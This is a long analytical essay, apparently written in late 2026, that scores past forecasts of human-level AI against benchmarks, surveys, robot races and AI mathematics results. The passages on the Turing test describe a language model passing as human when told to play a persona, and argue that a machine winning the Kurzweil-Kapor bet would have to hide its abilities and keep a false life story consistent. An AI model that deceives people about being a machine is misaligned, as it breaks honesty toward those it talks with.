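Part of that gap comes from how task length and success are measured. METR's times come from capable programmers who were new to the code, and an expert in the system might be up to ten times faster. Of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out much of what makes real work awkward. The choice of success rate matters a great deal too. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but reach 80% only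 on 15-minute tasks, so people can accurately describe the same agents as able to handle hours of work or only minutes.

Naam's figures count against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. They bear less directly on Müller and Bostrom's question, because AI research is not a typical profession. An average office worker asked to launch a training run would nearly always fail. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is a closer test. It gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that score highest on its overall index of ability. Live Science reports that in an outside firm's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked below the model it replaced.

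Models seem to be weakest at judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but less well where even experts would disagree about them.

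Many jobs also require physical work. In 2020, the University of Chicago economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do about 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Their study was about the pandemic, but the figure is also a rough upper limit on the share of jobs that AI could do as well as a typical worker without robots. The share would be lower in poorer countries, where more people farm, build and carry things. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, but no company sells a robot that can go to an unfamiliar house and repair the boiler.

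The absence of mass unemployment is only limited evidence that machines cannot yet do most professions. The definition concerns what a machine can do, and employers take years to reorganise around a new tool. Alexander calls this delay the diffusion gap, and measures it from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the point when AI does half of them. He gives even odds that it will last less than ten years, and a 25% chance that it will last less than three. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them.

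Inside OpenAI that delay should be short, so a survey of its researchers may be better evidence than national statistics. The company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That is a very large share, but researchers who thought the agents could do their colleagues' jobs would presumably have given up nearly the whole team.

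Human-level AI has probably not arrived by Müller and Bostrom's definition, and physical work is the clearest reason. The pooled forecast scores 0.04. Someone who reads "most professions" as most office professions can reasonably argue that human-level AI has arrived, but that argument rests on tests of separate tasks. A profession also requires a person to keep working for months, remember what happened and notice when a plan has gone wrong.

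The deadline for one confident forecast from the period has already passed. Muehlhauser, who by 2016 was working for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tightened Müller and Bostrom's wording in his review of the evidence. To qualify, a machine had to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the American government's list, after at most six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. He confidently predicted that no such machine would exist within ten years, and he was right. Manual jobs alone are enough to show this, because the list of occupations is so broad. The same review gives his 70% interval as 10 to 120 years. Splitting the remaining 30% evenly would leave a 15% chance of arrival within ten years, which is too high for a confident prediction against it, so he presumably thought the wait was more likely to exceed 120 years than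 to be under ten.

### Every task, better and more cheaply

The stricter definition that Grace and her colleagues used in 2016 is much easier to apply, because a single exception shows that it hasn't been met. They told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury, but the definition still covers bathing patients, laying bricks and all other manual work. It also covers programming work that AI agents often fail at. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

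The definition also requires machines to do the work "more cheaply", so a machine that matches a person but costs more would not yet count. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than most of the world's professionals earn in a year. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are surely lower than its list prices, and a researcher who spends this much may get the work of several assistants.

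By this definition, human-level AI has clearly not arrived. The researchers' combined forecast gave it a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. A straight line between those points gives 11% for the end of 2026 and a score of about 0.01. This forecast looks better than that of the pooled 2013 respondents mostly because it concerned a harder milestone.

### Kurzweil's dates and the bet with Kapor

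Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. His test for it is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Loose versions of that test are easy to pass. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it over the actual human 73% of the time.

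In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. They made the $20,000 bet through the Long Now Foundation, and the winnings will go to charity. In the test, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

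Kapor argued that human intelligence grows out of having a body and a life, and that a skilled questioner would notice if a machine had neither. Two hours is enough time to ask about experiences such as a broken wrist or a brother's wedding, but modern models have been trained on novels, diaries and forums that describe many of them. The models are more likely to fail by showing too much knowledge. A candidate who can discuss Tamil verse, tax law and the proof of a hard theorem is clearly not a person, so a winning machine would have to hide most of its ability and keep its life story consistent throughout. Developers usually train chatbots to admit that they are machines, so someone would have to build a contestant specifically for the test.

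Kurzweil looks more likely than Kapor to win their bet, which has three years left, but a win would not settle much about human-level AI. A program could impersonate a person for a day and still be unable to run a payroll department or install a kitchen, so Kurzweil could win in 2029 with Müller and Bostrom's condition still unmet.

Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up better than its early critics expected. Wait But Why reported in 2015 that many people still thought his timeline outrageously overzealous. The *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of such predictions, says Bill Gates replied in June 2016 that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil said. Since 2029 was then thirteen years away, Gates's reply, taken literally, means 2081 or later.

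The 2045 date cannot be scored yet. Kurzweil predicted that by then, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote. He allowed sixteen years to get there from human-level AI, which is longer than some current forecasts allow.

### How far the forecasts have moved

Forecasters have revised their dates since the essays appeared, which gives some provisional evidence about whether 2040 was too early or too late. The most useful comparison is between surveys that repeat the same question. In 2022, AI Impacts again asked machine learning researchers about human-level AI, using the "every task" definition, and 738 replied. Overall, they gave even odds of it arriving within 37 years. The *Timeline of AI timelines* describes this as a drop of about eight years from 2016. That is true of the wait, but six of those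 years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059.

Grace, Stewart and their colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and the even-odds date moved much further, to 2047, about thirteen years earlier than in 2022. The even-odds date for machines being able to do every *occupation* was 2116. The same question had given 2138 in 2016 and 2164 in 2022, so the experts' forecast moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier while AI kept improving, which mostly shows how loosely they held it.

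In 2017 Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, asked 849 people a question closer to Müller and Bostrom's. Most of them were members of the public who had read an article about AI. Those readers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2026 and 90% by 2060. The AI experts in his sample didn't reach 90% until 2109, and the roboticists didn't until 2118. Perhaps the roboticists gave a later date because they knew how poorly robots handle objects and were thinking about physical jobs.

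The newest large panel expects AGI later than the news would suggest. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Both groups answered between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

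Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that headlines tend to drop. Panelists first gave the probability of that happening, with a median of 80%, and then the year, assuming that it did. Their conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 2050 figure by 80% gives about a 40% chance by that year. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which a straight line between the two points puts around 2057 or 2058. These calculations describe the panel only roughly, because they again combine medians from different questions. Panelists were also forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could easily be later than when it is built.

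The panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. It also forecast METR's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for one new model. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If the benchmark extrapolations that Naam criticises are right about benchmarks, models had reached eight hours by the autumn of 2026. Forecasters who underestimate progress over the next six months may well underestimate it over the next twenty years, though a benchmark covers much less than an economy does.

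The forecasters with the shortest dates moved furthest in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and timelines, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. Their dates then slipped, and by the turn of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that median forward to mid-2028. The summer update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

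On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose the world's best human researchers than lose it. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also put the chance at 35% to 65% that, before 2028, AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work.

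| Who | Milestone | Earlier even-odds date | Latest even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2047 |
| Same surveys | Every occupation | 2138 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Non-physical work at a high professional level | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 2034 |
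| Lifland, August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 |

The last milestone covers only one profession, so it could be reached in 2027 without AI being human-level under either survey definition. Differences like this account for much of the gap between 2027 and 2050.

The November change also rests heavily on a single estimate, by METR, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so almost no outsider can judge how convincing it was. Several prominent people shortened their timelines in the same few weeks, but they were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than independent judgements would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's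 No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been describing their own pace.

His complaint matches a general rule about forecasts. If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If everybody expects next year's survey to give an earlier date, the respondents ought to give that date now. The long drift towards earlier dates for human-level AI therefore suggests that researchers had been slow to respond to the evidence. It does not prove that the new dates are right, and the AI Futures Project moved its own forecast later and then earlier again within twenty months.

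If human-level AI came in 2030, the pooled forecast from 2013 would look slow but not absurd, because the straight line gives a 28% chance by then. If the spring panel is right, 2040 was too early. Alexander's position has changed less than it seems. His 2016 FAQ put superintelligence decades to centuries away. He now gives even odds of AGI by 2034, and in the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and superintelligence in the late 2030s. That is about two decades after the FAQ, just inside its range.

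### Ten per cent within twenty years

In 2016, Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the risk was close enough to spend money on, so it needed only a minimum probability. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The *Timeline of AI timelines* lists nearly the same forecast from him in August 2021: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100.

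Karnofsky's "at least 10%" is hard to score because it is also compatible with higher probabilities. A forecast of exactly 10% would get a Brier score of 0.81 if transformative AI arrived by 2036 and 0.01 if it didn't, while a forecast of 40% would get 0.36 or 0.16. His forecast works better as a claim that transformative AI by 2036 couldn't reasonably be ruled out, and ten years later few informed people would rule it out.

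He defined transformative AI by its effects, so it could also arrive well after human-level AI, delayed by the same slow adoption that keeps people in their jobs. In late 2026 AI had not changed the world on the scale of farming or steam power. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated how large AI's effect would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance of a rating of 9 or above. Their average expected rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in the nine months since they first answered the question.

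## How did the dates for particular tasks fare?

The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave dates for 32 tasks, from winning at poker to folding laundry and proving new theorems. Many of those dates have passed. A task counted as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab wanted to. AI Impacts showed each researcher four tasks at random. As with human-level AI, half of them named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and half gave the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. Even if all 352 people answered every question they were shown, each task had only about 44 respondents, split between the two versions of the question, so a single date below may rest on the opinions of about 22 people.

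### Levermore's score

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the answers six and a half years after the survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). The survey called a task feasible if a lab could get AI to do it within a year, so he compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He used only the answers from people who had named years. He estimated that they had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible, and he judged that 10 were, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

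To calculate a Brier score (where lower is better), Levermore needed a probability for each task at five and a half years. He used the one the researchers had given for the closest earlier date. They had given a winning StarCraft program a 50% chance within five years and 90% within ten, so he counted that forecast as 50%. They had given a good school history essay a 10% chance within two years and 50% within seven, so he counted that as 10%, although a straight line between those points would give nearly 40%. The researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on every task.

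Another copy of the post, on AI Impacts' blog, gives 0.19. It is the original version of 1 March 2023, and Levermore changed his mind about two tasks two days later. He had counted StarCraft as done and decided that it wasn't. He had also judged that AI could not yet explain a game-playing machine's moves to a layman, and decided that it could. The total stayed at ten. The StarCraft change made no difference to the score, since a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whichever way things turn out. But the researchers had given only 10% to the explanations, so that change turned a good forecast into a bad one and added

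$$\frac{0.9^2-0.1^2}{32}=0.025$$

to the average. Working through his published table gives 0.1875 before the changes and 0.2125 after, which round to his two figures.

One debatable verdict can therefore remove most of the researchers' lead over a coin toss, and the verdict on the school essay nearly did. A reader of the post asked ChatGPT to write 1,200 words on whaling and the industrial revolution, and a friend who had taught history gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore marked the task as not done, though he later said he thought GPT-4 could do it. Counting it as done would have raised the score to about 0.24.

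He also tested whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. He reports that the score would have been 0.26 if every forecast wait had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every wait had been 1.5 times shorter. He concluded that the researchers had the general pace about right. The margin may be smaller, because applying his rounding rule to the published medians gives 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones, though both are still worse than 0.21.

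The researchers were much less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers deserve credit for getting the total nearly right, since nobody could have known it in 2016, but their knowledge of computer vision, games and robots added almost no further accuracy.

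### Alexander's regrading

Alexander went through the same list in June 2023 and at first was even more impressed. By his count, the 2016 researchers had dated six tasks too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the range between their 10% and 90% dates. They had been 90% sure that a machine would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and none had. The forecasts look slightly worse in his table, where three more tasks arrived up to a year after their forecast dates. He seems to have counted those as correct.

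Alexander then looked at the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts asked a mostly new group about the same tasks. Nine had already happened earlier than this group expected, and none had happened late. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did. Three were done before the survey went out. For example, the program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected a machine to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to his judges, completed five more tasks, which the respondents had thought were four to ten years away.

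The contrast between "six and six" and "nine and none" is partly an accident of timing. The earliest median date anyone gave in 2022 was 2024, for Angry Birds, and Alexander was grading in the middle of 2023. No forecast could yet have been too early, so every task that had happened was bound to count as a surprise. The eight extreme misses are better evidence. With well-judged ranges, about three tasks in 32 should ever arrive before their 10% date, and at least five did so within a year even if we leave out those already finished. (The true number may be higher. Alexander's table for 2016 lists noisy speech transcription and building a 3D scene from video as done by 2022, while his table for 2022 lists both as undone.)

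### A fixed distance from today?

A similar group of experts answered the same questions six years later and did much worse. Alexander suspects that the experts were choosing a number of years to convey how hard a task seemed, rather than predicting a date. A researcher who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. If somebody solves the problem in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. He compares this to Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away.

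If researchers always placed a task the same number of years away, every date should have slipped by six years between the surveys. If they had particular calendar dates in mind and learned nothing new, no date should have slipped. Alexander found a median slip of three years, halfway between the two. The mean slip was only about one year because the dates for three tasks moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics contest by 24 and a best-selling novel by 14.

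In 2016, the median forecast was exactly ten years for fifteen of the 32 tasks. In 2022, it was exactly five years for sixteen of them. Eight tasks went from ten years to five, so their forecast dates barely moved, as we would expect if respondents had real dates in mind. But the nine tasks with medians of three to six years in 2016 still had medians of two to five years in 2022. Many respondents seem to have used "five years" to mean "soon", even for things that had already happened.

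Later evidence counts against a fixed distance as a general rule. Grace and colleagues repeated the 32 questions in the autumn of 2023, a year after the previous round. A fixed distance would have moved the dates one year later. Instead they moved one year earlier on average (21 tasks moved earlier and 11 later), so the typical wait shrank by about two years. There had been an earlier shift in 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their date for a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. (The 2059 comes from a different way of combining the answers. The plain median in 2016 was 2046.) Researchers evidently do revise their dates when they see something impressive. ChatGPT moved their dates more than several years of papers had, perhaps because all of them could try it.

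So Alexander's explanation seems right for the near tasks and wrong for the distant ones. The 2022 group also looks better now than it did when he wrote in June 2023, because nobody could have known then that its dates for the hardest mathematics were far closer to the truth than those of 2016.

### Eleven tasks in December 2026

The other half of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so their forecasts can now be graded without rounding. The table quotes the central words of eleven questions, because short paraphrases have sometimes changed the task. Alexander's list, for example, has machines folding laundry as well as "the best humans", but the respondents only had to imagine a machine as good as an ordinary shop worker.

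| Task | 2016 median | Chance by 2026, as given in 2016 | 2022 median | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2020 | 90% | 2024 | No known public win, but very probably feasible |
| Beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", seeing only the screen | 2021 | 70% | 2025 | No public win, but probably feasible |
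| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2021 | 55% | 2027 | Not shown |
| Translate like "a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" | 2023 | 50% | 2027 | Done, by about 2024 |
| A high-school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2023 | 25% | 2025 | Done, 2023 |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2026 | 50% | 2025 | Done, 2021 |
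| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", on general-purpose robots | 2026 | 57.5% | 2027 | Not shown |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", on two legs | 2026 | 30% | 2032 | Done in effect, April 2026 |
| Fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2046 | 1% | 2032 | Not shown |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2051 | 5% | 2027 | Done, 2025 |
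| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today" | 2066 | 5% | 2037 | Done, 2026, on most readings |

The researchers predicted the order of the tasks nearly backwards. AI has done the two tasks they expected last, but nobody has publicly shown it doing the three they expected first.

The ten-year chances for these eleven tasks add up to 4.4. Six are done, or eight if the two games count as feasible, so the researchers were somewhat too cautious about the total. Their Brier score is 0.48, or 0.37 with the games counted, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. The list includes the most famous surprises, which makes the researchers look worse than a fair sample would. But adding the nine other tasks that Levermore had marked as done by 2023 only lowers the score to 0.38, or 0.32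 with the games.

**Games.** In 2019 Google's DeepMind laboratory built AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players. It took much of its information directly from the game's software rather than from an image of the screen, and it was not clearly better than the very best professionals. DeepMind then moved on to other work. Angry Birds has attracted even less effort. A laboratory could simulate the game with little computing power and let a program practise on millions of levels, using the score as immediate feedback on each shot. A well-funded team would be very unlikely to need more than a year, which is all the survey required. Graders who wait for a public result can misjudge tasks like these, because the absence of one may only mean that nobody cared enough to produce it.

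**Writing and code.** OpenAI's Codex could write sorting programs in 2021, five years ahead of the median forecast. One could object that the survey allowed the system "only" a description of a sorted list and some examples, while Codex was trained on many sorting programs. But it seems fair to apply that limit to the request and not to the training, since a student who has read textbooks can still write a program from a specification. The plagiarism test in the essay task also needs interpreting. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for copied passages, which language models easily avoid. Schools have since bought software that tries to recognise machine-written prose, but the researchers were not forecasting whether a system could get past that.

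Translation took longer to settle. The survey had asked only for the level of an untrained bilingual, and both 2023 graders marked the task as not done. In the 2024 round of WMT, the field's main annual contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs, in a ranking that also included professional human translations.

The researchers' caution has held up best so far on writing a best-selling novel. No openly machine-written novel appears to have made the best-seller list. But the list records sales, which depend on the author's name, the publisher's money and readers' willingness to buy a book by a machine. AI could be capable of writing a good enough novel years before one made the list, or a bad one could sell well as a curiosity.

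The 5-kilometre race is the clearest success among the physical tasks in the survey. Bell (2026), in *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing*, reports that a self-steering robot built by the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in April 2026 in 50 minutes 26 seconds, against a human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. The robot averaged 143 seconds a kilometre over four times the survey's distance. At that pace it would finish 5 kilometres in 11 minutes 57 seconds, compared with the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished the half-marathon in 48 minutes 19 seconds but lost because the rules favoured autonomy.

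A year earlier, the winner of the first humanoid half-marathon took two hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes, and a helper ran alongside it with his hands close to its back in case it fell (Lau, 2025, *Chinese robots ran against humans in the world's first humanoid half-marathon*). Only six of the 21 robots finished that race, according to Instrumentation.co.za's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026). The 2026 winner had liquid cooling to keep its joints near 60°C, and crews could swap a battery in about ten seconds. Robots have also improved at sprinting. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) gives a time of 8.86 seconds in August, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58.

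The median researcher in 2016 predicted that the 5-kilometre task would take ten years, which was right, although no robot has raced the world's best runners over that distance. Some of the entrants also did very badly, including one that collapsed at the start. The respondents of 2022 also said ten years, which made their date 2032. This task fits Alexander's idea of a fixed distance better than any other on the list.

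Robots' hands have lagged behind their legs. In 2025 the start-up Dyna Robotics had a robot fold napkins for 24 hours with a success rate above 99%, but at only about 60% of a person's speed, and napkins are much easier to fold than shirts. Google DeepMind reported in November 2026, when it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Those parts are rigid, and the robot handles the same ones all day. Robot arms have also built small models out of plastic bricks, but nobody seems to have shown one that could open any brick set from a toy shop, sort several thousand pieces and follow the instructions to the end. One dropped or misplaced brick can spoil everything built on top of it, so a 96% success rate would be far too low for this task.

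### Theorems forty years early

The Putnam is a contest for university students in North America, with twelve problems worth ten points each. In many years half the contestants score two points or fewer. In 2016 the median researcher gave machines a 10% chance of matching the best contestants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, which had been public for a year. The best human score was 90. In December the start-up Axiom Math produced computer-checked proofs for all twelve problems of the new contest, though some came after the students' six hours were up. Machines did the task about 26 years before the median date and six years before the 10% date.

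Research mathematics is harder to grade. At the end of 2025 the examples were still modest. Harmonic's program Aristotle settled a version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but that version was easier than the one he had probably meant. Within a year AI was solving problems that had defeated specialists for decades. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted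 a five-page paper by its model Claude that answers another famous question, the invariant subspace problem, with a counterexample.

Any of these would be publishable in a top journal, so the difficulty of the theorems is no longer in doubt. The remaining doubts are about two other conditions in the question. The machine had to prove such theorems "routinely", and *Quanta Magazine* reported in November that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, which is routine use but mostly not autonomous work. The machine also had to come up with the theorems itself, whereas people had posed all these famous problems. That condition is less demanding than it sounds, because a long proof consists largely of smaller theorems that somebody has to think of first, and many published theorems are less interesting than those. It is less clear whether AI can choose questions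 that mathematicians will care about. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners raised a similar worry in September. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but called solving them only a proxy for understanding.

The median date in 2016 was 2066. The researchers who gave probabilities were more pessimistic, and put the chance within fifty years at 40%. But those who named years had put their 10% date at 2026, so the result falls at the very edge of their range, and events given a 10% chance do sometimes happen. The Putnam result falls well outside their range.

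The 2023 survey's forecasts are harder to excuse. Its respondents had already used ChatGPT, yet their combined forecast put publishable theorems by AI 22 years away. It put a newly added task, solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house before AI could do either kind of mathematics, in 17 years. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved three years after the survey. The new question required a machine to work without human help, so an assisted proof may not strictly count.

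The forecasters were probably ranking tasks by how hard people find them. Few people can prove a publishable theorem, while most can learn to fold a shirt. But proofs suit machines very well because software can check every step. Developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever a proof passes, with no need for an expert to read the failures.

### What the essays said was hard

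Urban had warned his readers against this mistake. In the post that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, he wrote that calculus, financial strategy and translation were "mind-numbingly easy" for a computer, while vision and movement were "insanely hard". He quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who said AI could do "essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" but not most of what people and animals do "without thinking". Urban argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these abilities, while chess feels hard because it is new. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

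The first half of Knuth's remark was false in 2015. Writing a decent history essay and proving a new theorem both require thinking, and no machine could do either. Programs were good at a narrower kind of thinking, about problems that people had already reduced to exact rules. Muehlhauser called the paradox "roughly true" but objected to Urban's examples, because machine translation still gave only the gist of a text after billions of dollars of investment.

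Some of the second half was also out of date. Urban's example of something "spectacularly difficult" for a computer was telling whether a dog was a dog or a cat. A year before he published, the winning entry in an online contest on that problem had labelled almost 99% of the photographs correctly. According to Alexander's grading, machines could sort unfamiliar objects into groups by 2021 and transcribe accented speech as well as a person by 2022. Urban also said that a computer would see only a flat collage of greys in a photograph of a black rock, but today's models describe such pictures easily.

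Then in 2026 a machine outran every human being, and running is a very clear example of something people do without thinking. The tasks that remain from the second half of Knuth's remark are mostly manual work and moving through cluttered places. Urban's evolutionary argument explains less here than it seems to. Running evolved over a far longer period than the human hand, yet robots learned to run first. A likelier reason is that running is easier to practice in simulation. Engineers can simulate a robot's legs on a road accurately enough for it to fall over millions of times without breaking anything. Cloth, or a thumb pressing on a small plastic brick, is much harder to simulate.

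Alexander's claim about reading was better founded when he made it. The *Superintelligence FAQ* says that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. Microsoft researchers had published something close to such a test in 2013, with multiple-choice questions about short stories that a seven-year-old could follow. By 2016 the best programs answered roughly 70% correctly, well below what a child who understood the stories would get. In January 2018 systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba matched human scores on a harder-looking test made from Wikipedia articles. But that test only required picking out the right phrase, and other researchers had already shown that adding one misleading sentence could badly confuse programs of this kind. These caveats no longer applied by 2023, when, according to the editor's note in the FAQ, GPT-4 outscored 89% of people on the bar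 exam. Alexander was describing the present and made no forecast about reading, but he offered the claim as a sign of how far AI had to go, and AI reached that level within about seven years.

In May 2015 Muehlhauser expected machine translation to stay below the level of a mid-level human translator for at least ten more years. Microsoft claimed in 2018 to have matched human translators on Chinese news. But when Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, the professionals preferred the human versions, so his forecast still held. The WMT results of 2024 suggest that it narrowly failed for ordinary prose in the larger languages, perhaps by a year, but probably held for literature, legal documents and small languages. In the same reply he said that computers did not yet beat people at Go "but they will soon", and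 they did ten months later.

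## How did the projections from computer power and brain science fare?

Urban based his case for human-level AI arriving soon on surveys and on a hardware argument he took from Kurzweil. Kurzweil estimated how many calculations the brain performs each second, then extended the trend in computing power per dollar to find the year when $1,000 would buy that much computing.

### A brain for $1,000

In the post that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, Urban puts the brain at 10 quadrillion ($10^{16}$) calculations per second. Kurzweil had taken a specialist's estimate for one region of the brain and scaled it up by weight. He repeated this for several regions and got similar totals. In 2015, Urban wrote, $1,000 bought about 10 trillion ($10^{13}$) calculations per second, or a thousandth of a brain. It had bought a millionth in 2005 and a billionth in 1995, so another thousandfold gain would produce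 an affordable match for the brain by 2025. If computing per dollar doubles every $T$ years, the date is

$$2015+T\log_2\frac{10^{16}}{10^{13}}\approx 2015+10\,T$$

Urban's 2025 date therefore requires a doubling every year. But in the same passage he describes Moore's Law as a doubling roughly every two years, which would give 2035. The faster rate is Kurzweil's. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was now doubling every year. He estimated the brain's computing power at twice Urban's figure and still expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020.

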